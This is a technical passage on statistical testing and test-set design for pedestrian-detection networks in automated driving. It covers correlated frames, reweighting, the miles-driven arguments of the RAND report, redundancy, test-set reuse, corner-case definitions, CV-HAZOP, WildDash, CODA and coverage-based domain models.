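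With 30 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 27.1. A set of 30,000 frames showing 1,000 pedestrians then carries about as much information as 1,100 independent frames. If the network makes no errors on them, the upper bound is roughly 0.27% instead of 0.01%. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the set would be equivalent to only about 7,700 independent frames. These figures are approximate because the correlation between frames falls as they move apart in time, and because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no errors.

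Gottschalk and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that frames are highly correlated if the car has moved less than 1 metre between them and have little correlation after 10 metres. At 30 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car moves 28 centimetres between frames, so keeping only frames 10 metres apart leaves about one in 36. The rule is assumed rather than measured, and in slow traffic the same pedestrian can remain in view for much longer than 10 metres.

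Counting encounters instead of frames removes this source of correlation, but encounters on the same drive still share the weather, the light and any dirt on the lens. If each drive contains 50 encounters with a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and 30,000 encounters from 600 drives give about as much information as 8,700 independent ones. More drives with fewer encounters each would therefore give more information for the same labelling effort.

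### Reweighting a set with the wrong frequencies

Engineers can sometimes estimate field performance from a set that does not match the ODD. Let wₖ be the share of pedestrians in the field who belong to group k, and rₖ the network's recall on that group. The overall recall in the field is the weighted sum:

R = Σ wₖrₖ

The test set supplies the recall for each group, and each group's share in the field can come from another source. Model A from the two-model example, with a recall of 99% on easy pedestrians and 50% on hard ones, has a raw score of 74.5% on a test set where half the pedestrians are hard. If hard pedestrians make up 2% of those in the field, the corrected recall is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 50% = 98.02%. Giving each easy pedestrian in the test set a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 and each hard one a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 makes the same correction.

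For model A, a half-hard set of 10,000 pedestrians is more informative than a random sample of the same size. The corrected overall recall has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, the same as for the random sample. But the recall on hard pedestrians has a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 3.5, because the set contains 5,000 of them instead of about 200.

If engineers care only about the overall figure, the best way to divide the sample is Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample size proportional to its field share multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For model A, about 9% of the sample would then be hard cases. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this method, but their formula uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, which would raise the hard share to 34%. With either formula, engineers need a first round of tests to estimate each group's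 failure rate.

Model A's estimated recall in the field depends on the weight given to each group of pedestrians. If nobody knows whether hard pedestrians make up 1% or 10% of those in the field, the recall could be anywhere from 98.5% to 94.1%, and no number of additional test images would narrow that range. Engineers would have to measure the shares on randomly chosen drives. This takes less work than full labelling, since somebody only has to record each pedestrian's group.

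Weighting also cannot make up for a group with no images, because there is no recall to multiply by the group's share. The images within each group must also resemble those in the field. Wiesbrock and Großmann express this as a uniformity hypothesis, under which every case in a group has the same probability of failure. Images of hard-to-detect pedestrians staged by engineers on a proving ground, all in the same coat, would violate it. So would frames that drivers saved because they looked interesting, since the probability of any given frame entering the set would be unknown.

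### Proving safety by driving

The same statistics apply to a whole vehicle. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

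| What the test should show about deaths, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The rate is lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driving 11 billion miles gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%, while 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance. If the cars were just 5% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require 215 billion miles.

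Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes much less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches the benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. For reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough. But a real car will have some crashes, which raises these distances to tens or hundreds of millions of miles.

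The estimates treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The journal version, *Driving to safety*, adds that developers will change the cars during a test lasting several years, so a different system will drive the early miles than the late ones.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculates more optimistically that millions of miles are typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" objective for fatal crashes with 95% confidence, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its conventional cars already have so few fatal crashes. His result differs less from the figure of 275 million miles than it seems to, since that figure is also in the millions. Both calculations imply that the required distance grows as the benchmark becomes safer.

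A performance set of pedestrians needs far fewer examples than a fatality test because it is used to estimate only the miss rate. Converting a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 into a death rate also requires knowing how often the car meets pedestrians, what share of misses lead to a collision and what share of collisions are fatal.

### Does redundant perception reduce the data needed?

Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, applied the mileage argument to labelled images. They started from the 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres on German roads in 2019. They assumed that the public would demand that automated cars be 10 to 100 times safer, and that perception may account for a tenth to a half of the acceptable risk. With one labelled frame every 1 to 10 metres, a direct test would need between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. In the best case, labelling would cost €1.16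 trillion, about a third of Germany's 2019 gross domestic product. They acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the best case would still require 15 billion frames.

A common answer is redundancy. Suppose two perception systems work in parallel, and the car misses a road user only if both fail. If each system fails with probability p, independently of the other, both fail with probability p². In the best case of the Wuppertal analysis, the combined system is allowed one failure in 5 billion kilometres, so each system is allowed one in about 71,000 kilometres. Engineers can demonstrate that rate with roughly 260,000 kilometres of failure-free test data for each system.

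Without independence, the probability that both fail is the product p² plus the covariance of the failures. For small p and a correlation ρ between the failures, this gives:

p(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

When p is about 1 in 71,000 and the correlation is 0.01, the first term is roughly 700 times as large as the second. The joint failure rate is then about a hundredth of the failure rate of one system, so redundancy reduces the data needed by a factor of at most 100, before allowing for testing the two systems separately.

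| Perception system | Frames needed, best case | Frames needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Single system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two, independent | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Three, independent | 1.5 million | 1.95 billion |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | 494 trillion |
| Three, correlation 0.01 | 5 billion | 94 trillion |

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation between the errors of small networks on simple image sets. For two networks that classified handwritten letters, the correlation was about 0.71 when they were trained on the same images and 0.58 when they were trained on separate ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlations were about 0.74 and 0.65. Using different network designs barely changed the results. When each of five networks was given a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as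 a crude stand-in for different sensors, the average correlation fell to about 0.25. Extra training to make the errors independent reduced it to 0.15, but some networks' accuracy collapsed.

At the correlations measured in these experiments, redundancy would reduce the test data needed by at most about a factor of ten. The networks were wrong on 8% to 35% of letters or photographs, and their results cannot be used to infer how often a good camera system and a good radar fail together. The experiments show that separate training and different designs do not guarantee that systems fail independently. Engineers would have to demonstrate low correlation for their own sensors, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating it directly takes about as much data as testing the combined system without a redundancy argument.

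### A statistical test for obstacle detection on trains

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Peleska, Brüning and colleagues designed a test for a similar problem, obstacle detection on freight trains that run without a driver or other staff. They confine machine learning to perception, so that engineers can certify the rest of the train's control system by conventional methods.

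They first analyse the trained network's layers mathematically and divide the possible input images into equivalence classes according to how the network processes them. They derive the classes from the network because people cannot define useful classes in terms of pixels. A statistical test that takes these classes into account then estimates the residual error probability, which is the chance that the trained network makes a safety-critical classification error, and gives an upper confidence limit for it. If the result is too high, the developers train the network further. The classes are meant to justify the claim that the test has exercised the whole network, which a random sample of images alone would not show.

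The estimate then goes into a model of the complete detection system, which has three modules, each with two channels, and a voter that accepts a result only if all three modules agree. Otherwise the train falls back to a safe state. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) describes the assessment in five steps, from the single channel to the complete system. Some failure probabilities remain as variables, so that engineers can see how each one affects the hazard rate and insert measured values later. Peleska and colleagues conclude that the system can achieve fewer than 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour on trains running at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a hazard, or some 3,400 years of continuous operation.

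This saving assumes that the redundant channels fail independently, and the Wuppertal experiments give reason to doubt that for channels that use similar networks and cameras. Wiesbrock and Großmann raise further objections to the Bremen approach. It assumes that the training and validation data are complete and representative, so it cannot reveal an imbalance in them. It has been shown to work on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but complex images may not divide into a manageable number of classes, and there may be too few labelled images to test each class.

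### Reusing the test set

All the calculations so far assume that the test images had no influence on the network. Suppose developers test 30 versions on the same 10,000 pedestrians and keep the best. If every version has a true recall of 98% and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of each score is 0.14 percentage points, and the best version will typically score about 98.3%. The extra 0.3 points are due to chance, so its expected recall on new images is still 98%.

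Inflation can grow much faster if developers use each score to design the next version. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the worst case, in which i submissions to a test set of size N raise the score by an amount on the order of √(i/N). An attacker can achieve this gain without learning anything about the task by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that score slightly better than chance and combining them by majority vote.

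Ordinary research seems to cause far less overfitting to the test set. Several groups have rebuilt well-known test sets, following the original procedures as closely as possible, and run old and new models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones despite the care taken. If overfitting were the main cause, newer models should have lost their lead, since their developers had more time to adapt them to the old images. But according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the best models lost the least accuracy.

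Researchers have proposed several reasons. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that the models are similar, so there are fewer distinct attempts than submissions. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), having many classes also makes overfitting harder. A detector that only separates pedestrians from background would have much less of this protection than an ImageNet classifier, which has a thousand classes.

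Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 settings, such as learning rates, and compared the setting that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing the setting on the test set inflated the score on every benchmark, but on CIFAR-10 the two methods picked the same setting in almost half of the runs. On the image benchmarks, the average inflation was about half the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

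The result is less reassuring for a safety case than for a ranking, because this inflation always makes the network look better than it is, whereas random variation can raise or lower the score and shrinks with more data. The experiment also tested a mild form of reuse, since choosing between 30 settings lets the test set influence the network much less than repeatedly studying failures and retraining does.

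The danger increases when a benchmark reports several criteria at once, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* With a single score, developers learn something from a new model only when it beats the record, but with many criteria there are many records to beat. In the worst case, the test-set size needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k for k submissions. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with up to 32,768 submissions each. The resulting model ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new overall records, and in 95% when the attacker saw results by task. These were deliberate attacks, and the paper leaves open how often normal development has the same effect. But developers get this richer kind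 of feedback when a test set reports a separate score for every slice.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets in reserve and turning each one into a validation set after use. Fresh images only partly solve the problem of repeated attempts. If a manufacturer tests ten networks whose miss rates are all exactly at the limit, each on its own new set of 30,000 encounters, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the engineers can allow each attempt only a 0.5% chance of a false pass, which raises the requirement to about 53,000 encounters per attempt. They must set the number of attempts before the first test.

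## Hazard analysis and failure analysis: building corner-case sets

Random samples contain too few rare cases for a useful test, so engineers have to search for them. They can work top-down, by analysing what can go wrong when a camera records a street and collecting images of each hazard, or bottom-up, by studying the network's mistakes and collecting more images like the ones it got wrong. Either way, they need to decide what counts as a corner case, and researchers disagree about that.

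### What counts as a corner case

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines a corner case as a situation in which the driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. Several later papers start from this definition. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture may be unpredictable, but it does not count because it is irrelevant to driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically far from the car's path does not count because the location is irrelevant. The definition also excludes critical situations that the system can predict, because the system should be able to deal with them.

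To apply the definition, Bolte and colleagues use one network to predict the next video frame from earlier ones and another to find relevant objects. Large prediction errors on a relevant object near the car's path indicate a corner case. This method needs video, so it cannot classify a single photograph. It also treats only eight mobile classes as relevant, including people, cars and bicycles, so it would ignore cargo lying on the road.

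Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopt this definition but sort corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect in theory:

- pixel level: faults in the image, such as glare at the end of a tunnel or a leaf on the windscreen;
- domain level: a change in the surroundings, such as heavy snow or a country that drives on the left;
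- object level: an unfamiliar object, such as a bear or a person with a walking frame;
- scene level: familiar objects in an unusual place or number, such as a fallen tree or a demonstration;
- scenario level: a pattern over several frames, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

They describe about 25 situations in enough detail to stage and film, but some do not fit the definition they adopt. An open level crossing absent from the network's training data is listed as a "novel scenario", although it poses no danger, and a dead pixel involves no object. According to *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), Heidecker and others later extended the levels to other sensors.

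*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a data set of unusual road objects, requires that an object block the car's path or be about to block it, and that it belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples reflect what people find difficult and ignore what the network has learned. They point out that the older levels treat a traffic jam as an anomaly, while existing systems from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams. They propose that an image x with label y is a corner case if it has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data:

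P(x, y) ≈ 0

A semantic corner case contains an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image. In a co-variate corner case, the whole image looks different, for example because of fog, but its contents belong to known classes.

The four approaches select different images:

| Situation | Bolte and colleagues | Breitenstein and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
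| A child runs out from behind a van, and the training data contain many similar scenes | Yes | Yes, scenario level | No, unless the child looks unusual | No |
| A fallen tree blocks the lane, and the training data contain no such scene | No, not a mobile object | Yes, scene level | Yes | Yes, if location affects the network's output |
| An empty street in fog, and the training data show only clear weather | No | Yes, domain level | No | Yes |
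| A rush-hour traffic jam, and the training data contain many | No, if the cars move predictably | Yes, scene level | No | No |

Under the definition by Schmidt and colleagues, fog stops being a corner case once developers train the network on foggy images. This is useful for choosing training data, but a safety case needs foggy test images most when the manufacturer claims that the car can handle fog. The definition also requires an estimate of probability, since almost every new image differs from every training image in some pixels. Schmidt and colleagues suggest measuring how close an image is to the training images in the network's internal representation, so the resulting set depends on that measure and on a chosen threshold.

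### Finding hazards with guide words

The top-down route starts without a network. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), an established method of risk analysis, to computer vision. They define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information between the scene and the output. The analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the vision process. Light sources illuminate objects, the light passes through a medium such as air, a camera converts it into data, and an algorithm interprets the data.
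2. Divide the process into seven "locations": light sources, medium, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
3. List the parameters that describe each location. Those of the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.
4. Combine every parameter with every guide word, a short expression such as "no", "more", "less" or "part of" that suggests a deviation from what the designers expect.
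5. Write down what each combination could mean, what would follow and which hazard would result.

Three simplified entries show the result:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
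| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in the dark |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in a magazine article that the work took nine experts a year. Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, gives the length of the list as over 1,000 entries.

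The list covers computer vision in general, so engineers have to select the entries that apply to their task. In a trial with stereo vision, six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and rejected 552. They could not decide on the other 106 from the test images alone. They then looked for the relevant hazards in three public data sets and found the most in KITTI, which contained 76 of them, or about 26%. Engineers can use the missing entries to decide what to record next, since each one describes a situation in words.

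To check whether the hazards matter, Zendel and colleagues outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The error rate in these areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate in the whole image, depending on the algorithm and data set. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference. The KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed in the same places as the cameras, for example on reflective surfaces. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017) reports that, in tests with nine algorithms, images containing hazards also tended to be difficult.

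These results support using the checklist to find difficult images, but they do not show that it is complete or that the hazards it lists are dangerous on a road. For the pedestrian network, "part of" might suggest a person half hidden behind a van, and "more" applied to particles might suggest dense fog. Whether either matters in the example ODD depends on the car's path and how often the situation occurs.

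### WildDash and its ten groups of hazards

*WildDash*, by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, describes a test set that the checklist's creators helped to build from it. The test set is for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The team removed most hazards that involve time, because the network processes single images, and reworded the rest for road scenes. Few hazards had enough real images for a separate test, and the cause of a hazard is often not clear from the image. Blur, for example, can come from motion or poor focus. The team therefore merged the hazards into ten groups: blur, road coverage, lens distortion, a visible bonnet, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as fog or snow, windscreen dirt or reflections, and unusual variations of an object.

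They took the images from dashcam videos on YouTube, looking for scenes with at least one hazard from many countries. From about 1,800 candidate frames, they chose 70 for a public validation set and 141 for a benchmark whose labels they keep secret. For each frame, they recorded whether each hazard was absent, low or high, so the benchmark can report a separate score for each severity.

The score is mean IoU, computed here from pixels instead of boxes and averaged over the classes. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 63.8% on Cityscapes and 15.4% on the WildDash benchmark. A network trained on 18,000 images from Mapillary Vistas, a more international data set, scored 52.3% on Mapillary and 29.8% on WildDash. The images from Cityscapes did not prepare the first network for other countries or cameras, so its fall does not measure the effect of hazards alone. The scores by severity give a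 closer view, here for the second network:

| Hazard | Mean IoU, hazard absent (%) | Low (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 |
| Visible bonnet | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 |

The network scored about half as high on severely overexposed images. Zendel and colleagues also list blur among the high-impact hazards, but the network did best on the most blurred images. The effect of particles may look small because the grouping combines dense fog with light snowfall. The groups are also small and differ in other ways. The network scored 19.6% in tunnels and 31.3% in cities, so a hazard that often occurs in tunnels would look harmful even if it had no effect. The scores suggest where to collect more images but do not establish what caused the errors.

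### Negative tests

WildDash also has 15 negative test cases, images on which a good network should signal that it cannot perform its task. Five are altered street scenes, for example upside down or with inverted colours. Five show mostly noise or a blank surface, and the other five show something other than a road, such as an aquarium or an indoor group photo. Other benchmarks commonly ignore regions labelled as unknown, so an image with only unknown content would not affect the score.

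An upside-down street still contains a road and a sky, so Zendel and colleagues accept either the obvious label or a signal that the output is invalid. The three networks they tested scored between 7.2% and 27.4% on these images. In the examples they show, confidence was much lower on altered and out-of-scope images than on an ordinary one, so a system might use low confidence to suppress the output. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) presents the successor, WildDash 2, which adds many out-of-domain frames, including a blank one.

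An empty list of boxes from the pedestrian network is ambiguous. It is correct for a picture of an aquarium, but for a picture of a street hidden by spray it could mean either that nobody is there or that the network cannot detect pedestrians through the spray. A negative test therefore requires a separate output for uncertainty. The engineers also have to combine negative tests with ordinary ones, since a useless network that always reports uncertainty would pass every negative test.

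Fifteen images are too few to support a strong claim. They are not a random sample of unsuitable inputs, and even if they were, passing all 15 would give an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate.

### From mistakes to test cases

The bottom-up route starts with a trained network and labelled recordings. Suppose the pedestrian network misses 400 of 20,000 pedestrians, or 2%. Engineers note properties of each missed pedestrian, such as distance, posture, clothing and anything the person carries. In 60 of the 400 cases, the person is under an umbrella.

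The 60 missed pedestrians with umbrellas mean little until the engineers know how many people with umbrellas the network found. If 600 of the 20,000 pedestrians have umbrellas, the network misses 10% of them and only 1.8% of the others. If 3,000 had umbrellas, the miss rate would be 2% in both groups, and the count would be high only because a rainy week put more umbrellas in the data. The engineers also have to compare people with and without umbrellas in the same weather, because rain itself could cause the misses.

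They then define the group as a test case, with a description that someone else could apply, for example "a pedestrian within 30 metres whose head is hidden by an open umbrella". They collect new images that fit the description from other streets and days, label them and set a pass mark. The original 60 images can go to the developers. They should treat false alarms the same way. If the network draws boxes around people on advertising posters, the new test contains posters, and the correct output is no box.

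Analysing misses requires labels for the people the network failed to find, and labelling is expensive. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) used human judgement to find the mistakes that matter. Two people shared control of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The "semantic driver" saw only the output of a segmentation network, in which each class has its own colour. The "safety driver" saw the normal picture and took over when the situation became dangerous. At each intervention, the system saved the last three seconds of driving.

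To get more mistakes, Kowol and colleagues stopped training the network after five passes through the data. The safety driver then intervened every 3.34 kilometres on average. The researchers selected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians and used the resulting 1,500 frames to replace the same number in the original training set of 5,100. Because these scenes contained more pedestrians than usual, the researchers also built a control set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They trained a network fully on each of the three data sets and tested it on 21 new corner-case scenes and 21 ordinary ones. In a second driving campaign, neither driver knew which data the network had learned from.

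| Training data | Pedestrian IoU on corner cases (%) | Pedestrian IoU on ordinary scenes (%) | Interventions | Distance driven (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0 | 49.4 | 13 | 121 |
| More pedestrians | 54.0 | 55.9 | 21 | 163 |
| Corner cases | 56.8 | 53.8 | 11 | 153 |

Which network scores best depends on the test set. The network trained on corner cases leads by 2.8 percentage points on corner cases, and the one trained on more ordinary pedestrians leads by 2.0 points on ordinary scenes. This is direct, if modest, evidence for keeping both kinds of test set. The scores are averages over five experiments, but Kowol and colleagues do not report how much the results varied.

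Most of the gain on corner cases came from having more pedestrians in the training data. That alone raised pedestrian IoU by 8 points, and choosing dangerous scenes added less than 3. The paper states that extra pedestrians had no positive effect, which is true of the mean over all classes but not of the pedestrian class. In the driving results, the largest difference is 21 interventions versus 11, but if interventions occurred independently, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than one time in ten.

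Another weakness of the method is that human drivers can hide some failures of perception. With practice, the semantic drivers learned to ignore small false patches of "pedestrian" because earlier frames had shown nothing there. An automated planner might have braked. The number of interventions therefore depends on the drivers as well as on the network.

### CODA: unusual objects from existing recordings

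Li and colleagues built CODA from existing recordings, mostly from ONCE, a Chinese data set of about a million scenes. Software first discarded the ground from the lidar points and grouped the rest into objects. It marked each object in the camera image and removed those that a segmentation network recognised as background, such as buildings. It then removed every object that an existing detector assigned to a common class. About 10% of the scenes remained. People checked these by hand and kept 1,057, about one in a thousand of the original scenes.

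CODA has 1,500 scenes, including 443 hand-picked from the driving data sets KITTI and nuScenes. It contains 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes that common benchmarks leave out, and traffic cones and barriers make up the majority.

Li and colleagues measured average recall, which is recall averaged over several IoU thresholds. On CODA, a box counts even if the detector gives it the wrong class. The table shows the detector with the best overall result for each of two training sets, and a third detector with a particularly large drop:

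| Detector and training data | Own test data (%) | All of CODA (%) | Common classes in CODA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 49.8 | 10.1 | 29.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 |

The best score was RetinaNet's recall of 12.8% on all of CODA. Much of the fall comes from objects the detectors were not trained to find, but even on common classes, such as pedestrians and cars, all three scores were well below those on the detectors' own data. The measure also penalises imprecise boxes. If an overlap of 50% is enough, RetinaNet's recall rises to 23.2%. These results date from 2022 and should not be taken to show how well current detectors perform.

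Li and colleagues chose average recall, which does not penalise false alarms, because CODA labels only the unusual objects. If false alarms were penalised, a correct box around an ordinary car would count as an error. A detector with a high CODA score would therefore still need a test for false alarms on fully labelled images.

More recently, Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found, a data set of small obstacles on the road, to test perception on unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar weather together.

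### Bias against the network that supplied the failures

A set made from one network's misses is unfair to that network. Suppose networks A and B each miss a share p of pedestrians, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The probability that B misses a person whom A has missed is:

P(B misses | A misses) = p + ρ(1 − p)

Suppose networks A and B each miss 2% of people, and their misses have a correlation of 0.7, close to what Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks trained on the same images. B then misses about 71% of the people A misses. On a test set made of A's misses, A finds nobody and B finds about 29%, although the two networks are equally good.

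The same effect can lead developers to credit a change that made no difference. Even if they only retrain A on the same data with a different random starting point, the new version will find some of the people whom the old one missed.

CODA shows how this bias can enter unnoticed. The detector that removed common objects from the ONCE scenes was a version of Cascade R-CNN, so the remaining objects are ones that a detector of this type tends to miss. Cascade R-CNN then scored lower than RetinaNet. Selection may contribute to the gap, but Li and colleagues explain it by the number of boxes each detector produced, 86 per image for RetinaNet and 21 for Cascade R-CNN. With at most ten boxes allowed, the two were almost equal. RetinaNet scored 10.2% on the ONCE scenes and 12.8% on the whole set. This is consistent with filtering having made those scenes harder, but they also come from a different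 country than the rest.

Engineers can remove most of the bias by testing on new images that fit the description of a failure group, as in the umbrella example. Network A will also do badly on the new images if umbrellas are a real problem, but it will score near its average if the original misses were due to chance. To compare networks, engineers can choose test cases from a hazard list, which does not depend on any network's errors, or collect failures from all the networks in the comparison. If they collect failures, a network added later will still have an advantage because the set includes none of the failures collected from it.

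One network's failures can also help improve another. In A-Eye, scenes that a barely trained network had handled badly improved a fully trained one. Both networks had the same design, however, so the experiment does not show that the scenes would help a different kind of network.

### What the score and the list leave open

Engineers can use a corner-case set to check whether a network meets a requirement for a described group of situations, and whether a new version handles that group better than the old one. None of the sets above was designed to measure how often a network fails in the field. CODA's 12.8% cannot be reweighted into such a rate, because the filter discarded an unknown number of corner cases. Li and colleagues note that stricter filter settings save labour but lose more of these cases. The figure of one intervention every 3.34 kilometres is not a field failure rate either,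 because it comes from a network that the researchers deliberately left half-trained.

The hardest objection to answer is that testing known cases provides little evidence about unknown ones. The guide words partly answer this by leading experts to combinations that no one has yet seen fail, but the experts still have to imagine the result. Negative tests also help, because a network can pass by detecting that an image of an aquarium is unlike a road, even if it can't recognise the aquarium. However, a good result on 15 strange images gives limited assurance that the network will handle a strange object in an otherwise normal street.

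Engineers can estimate how much their list of failure groups leaves out. They sort misses from randomly chosen drives into groups and count the groups that contain exactly one miss. That count divided by the total number of misses is the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next miss belongs to a group not yet seen. With 200 misses and 14 groups of one, the estimate is 7%. It assumes that misses are independent, depends on how finely the engineers divide the groups and does not account for how serious each miss is. The drives must be random because misses from a corner-case set reflect what the engineers were looking for.

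## Coverage calculations: sets built from a model of driving conditions

To build a coverage set, engineers first list the factors that describe the car's driving conditions and the values each factor can take. They can then count the values, or combinations of values, that have no image. This count misses any factor that nobody listed. Engineers cannot easily calculate what is missing from a corner-case set, which contains hazards that experts listed or situations in which a network has already failed.

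### Representativeness and completeness

"Covering the ODD" can mean two different things. A set is representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they do in the ODD. It is complete if every listed condition or combination occurs at least once. Suppose the list has two factors, weather and light, with two values each, and the engineers can afford 400 images:

| Condition | Share of driving | Images in set A | Images in set B |
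|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, full daylight | 80% | 320 | 100 |
| Dry, low sun | 15% | 60 | 100 |
| Light rain, full daylight | 4.9% | 20 | 100 |
| Light rain, low sun | 0.1% | 0 | 100 |

Set A is about as representative as 400 images can be, but it is incomplete. It has images of rain and images of low sun, but none of both together. Set B is complete, but rain with low sun is 250 times as common in it as on the road. A gap like the one in set A is likely, since a random sample of 400 images has a 67% chance of containing no rain with low sun. Engineers would need about 3,000 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one image with both.

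A single set can have both properties if it is large enough. To include 30 images of the rarest condition at its true frequency, the set must contain about 30,000 images. A separate coverage set with 30 images of each condition needs only 120. If the engineers know the shares in the second column, they can also estimate the average by reweighting the coverage set's results, though this works only for conditions that the list distinguishes.

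### From the ODD to a domain model

An ODD description such as "city streets by day, without heavy rain" is too vague to count with. Engineers turn it into a domain model, a table of factors with a fixed choice of values for each. For the pedestrian network, the work has six steps:

1. List the factors that could affect detection, such as weather, light, clothing and occlusion. Sources include the ODD, road-construction rules, accident databases, sensor experts and hazard lists such as CV-HAZOP.
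2. Cut continuous factors into intervals. Distance, for example, could have boundaries at 10 and 25 metres.
3. Exclude combinations that cannot occur or lie outside the ODD.
4. Tag every existing image with its value for each factor.
5. Calculate which required combinations have no image.
6. Record, stage or generate images of the missing combinations.

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch apply this approach to a consumer-safety test in which a child crosses in front of a car at a junction. Their model has ten factors, including time of day, haze, road surface, shadows, the person's pose and the contrast with the background, which give 11,520 combinations. A rule that wet or icy roads always show reflections removes 2,304 of them, leaving 9,216.

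The Bosch team offers that rule only as an illustration, but it shows why exclusions need care. A wet road under a dull sky may reflect very little, and once the rule has removed that combination, later calculations will not show it as missing.

Tagging is often the most laborious step. According to Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues, public data sets typically lack the necessary annotations, and some factors require extra measurements during recording. An annotator cannot determine a pedestrian's exact distance from an ordinary photograph, for example. For the last step, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, at Bosch and the University of Kassel, propose a method that starts from requirements and adds synthetic images to data sets that have coverage gaps. Synthetic images help only if the network reacts to them as it would to real ones, which engineers have to check separately.

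### Pairwise coverage

Each new factor multiplies the number of combinations, so engineers soon cannot test them all. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, instead requires every combination of values of any t factors to appear in at least one test case. When t = 2, it is called pairwise testing.

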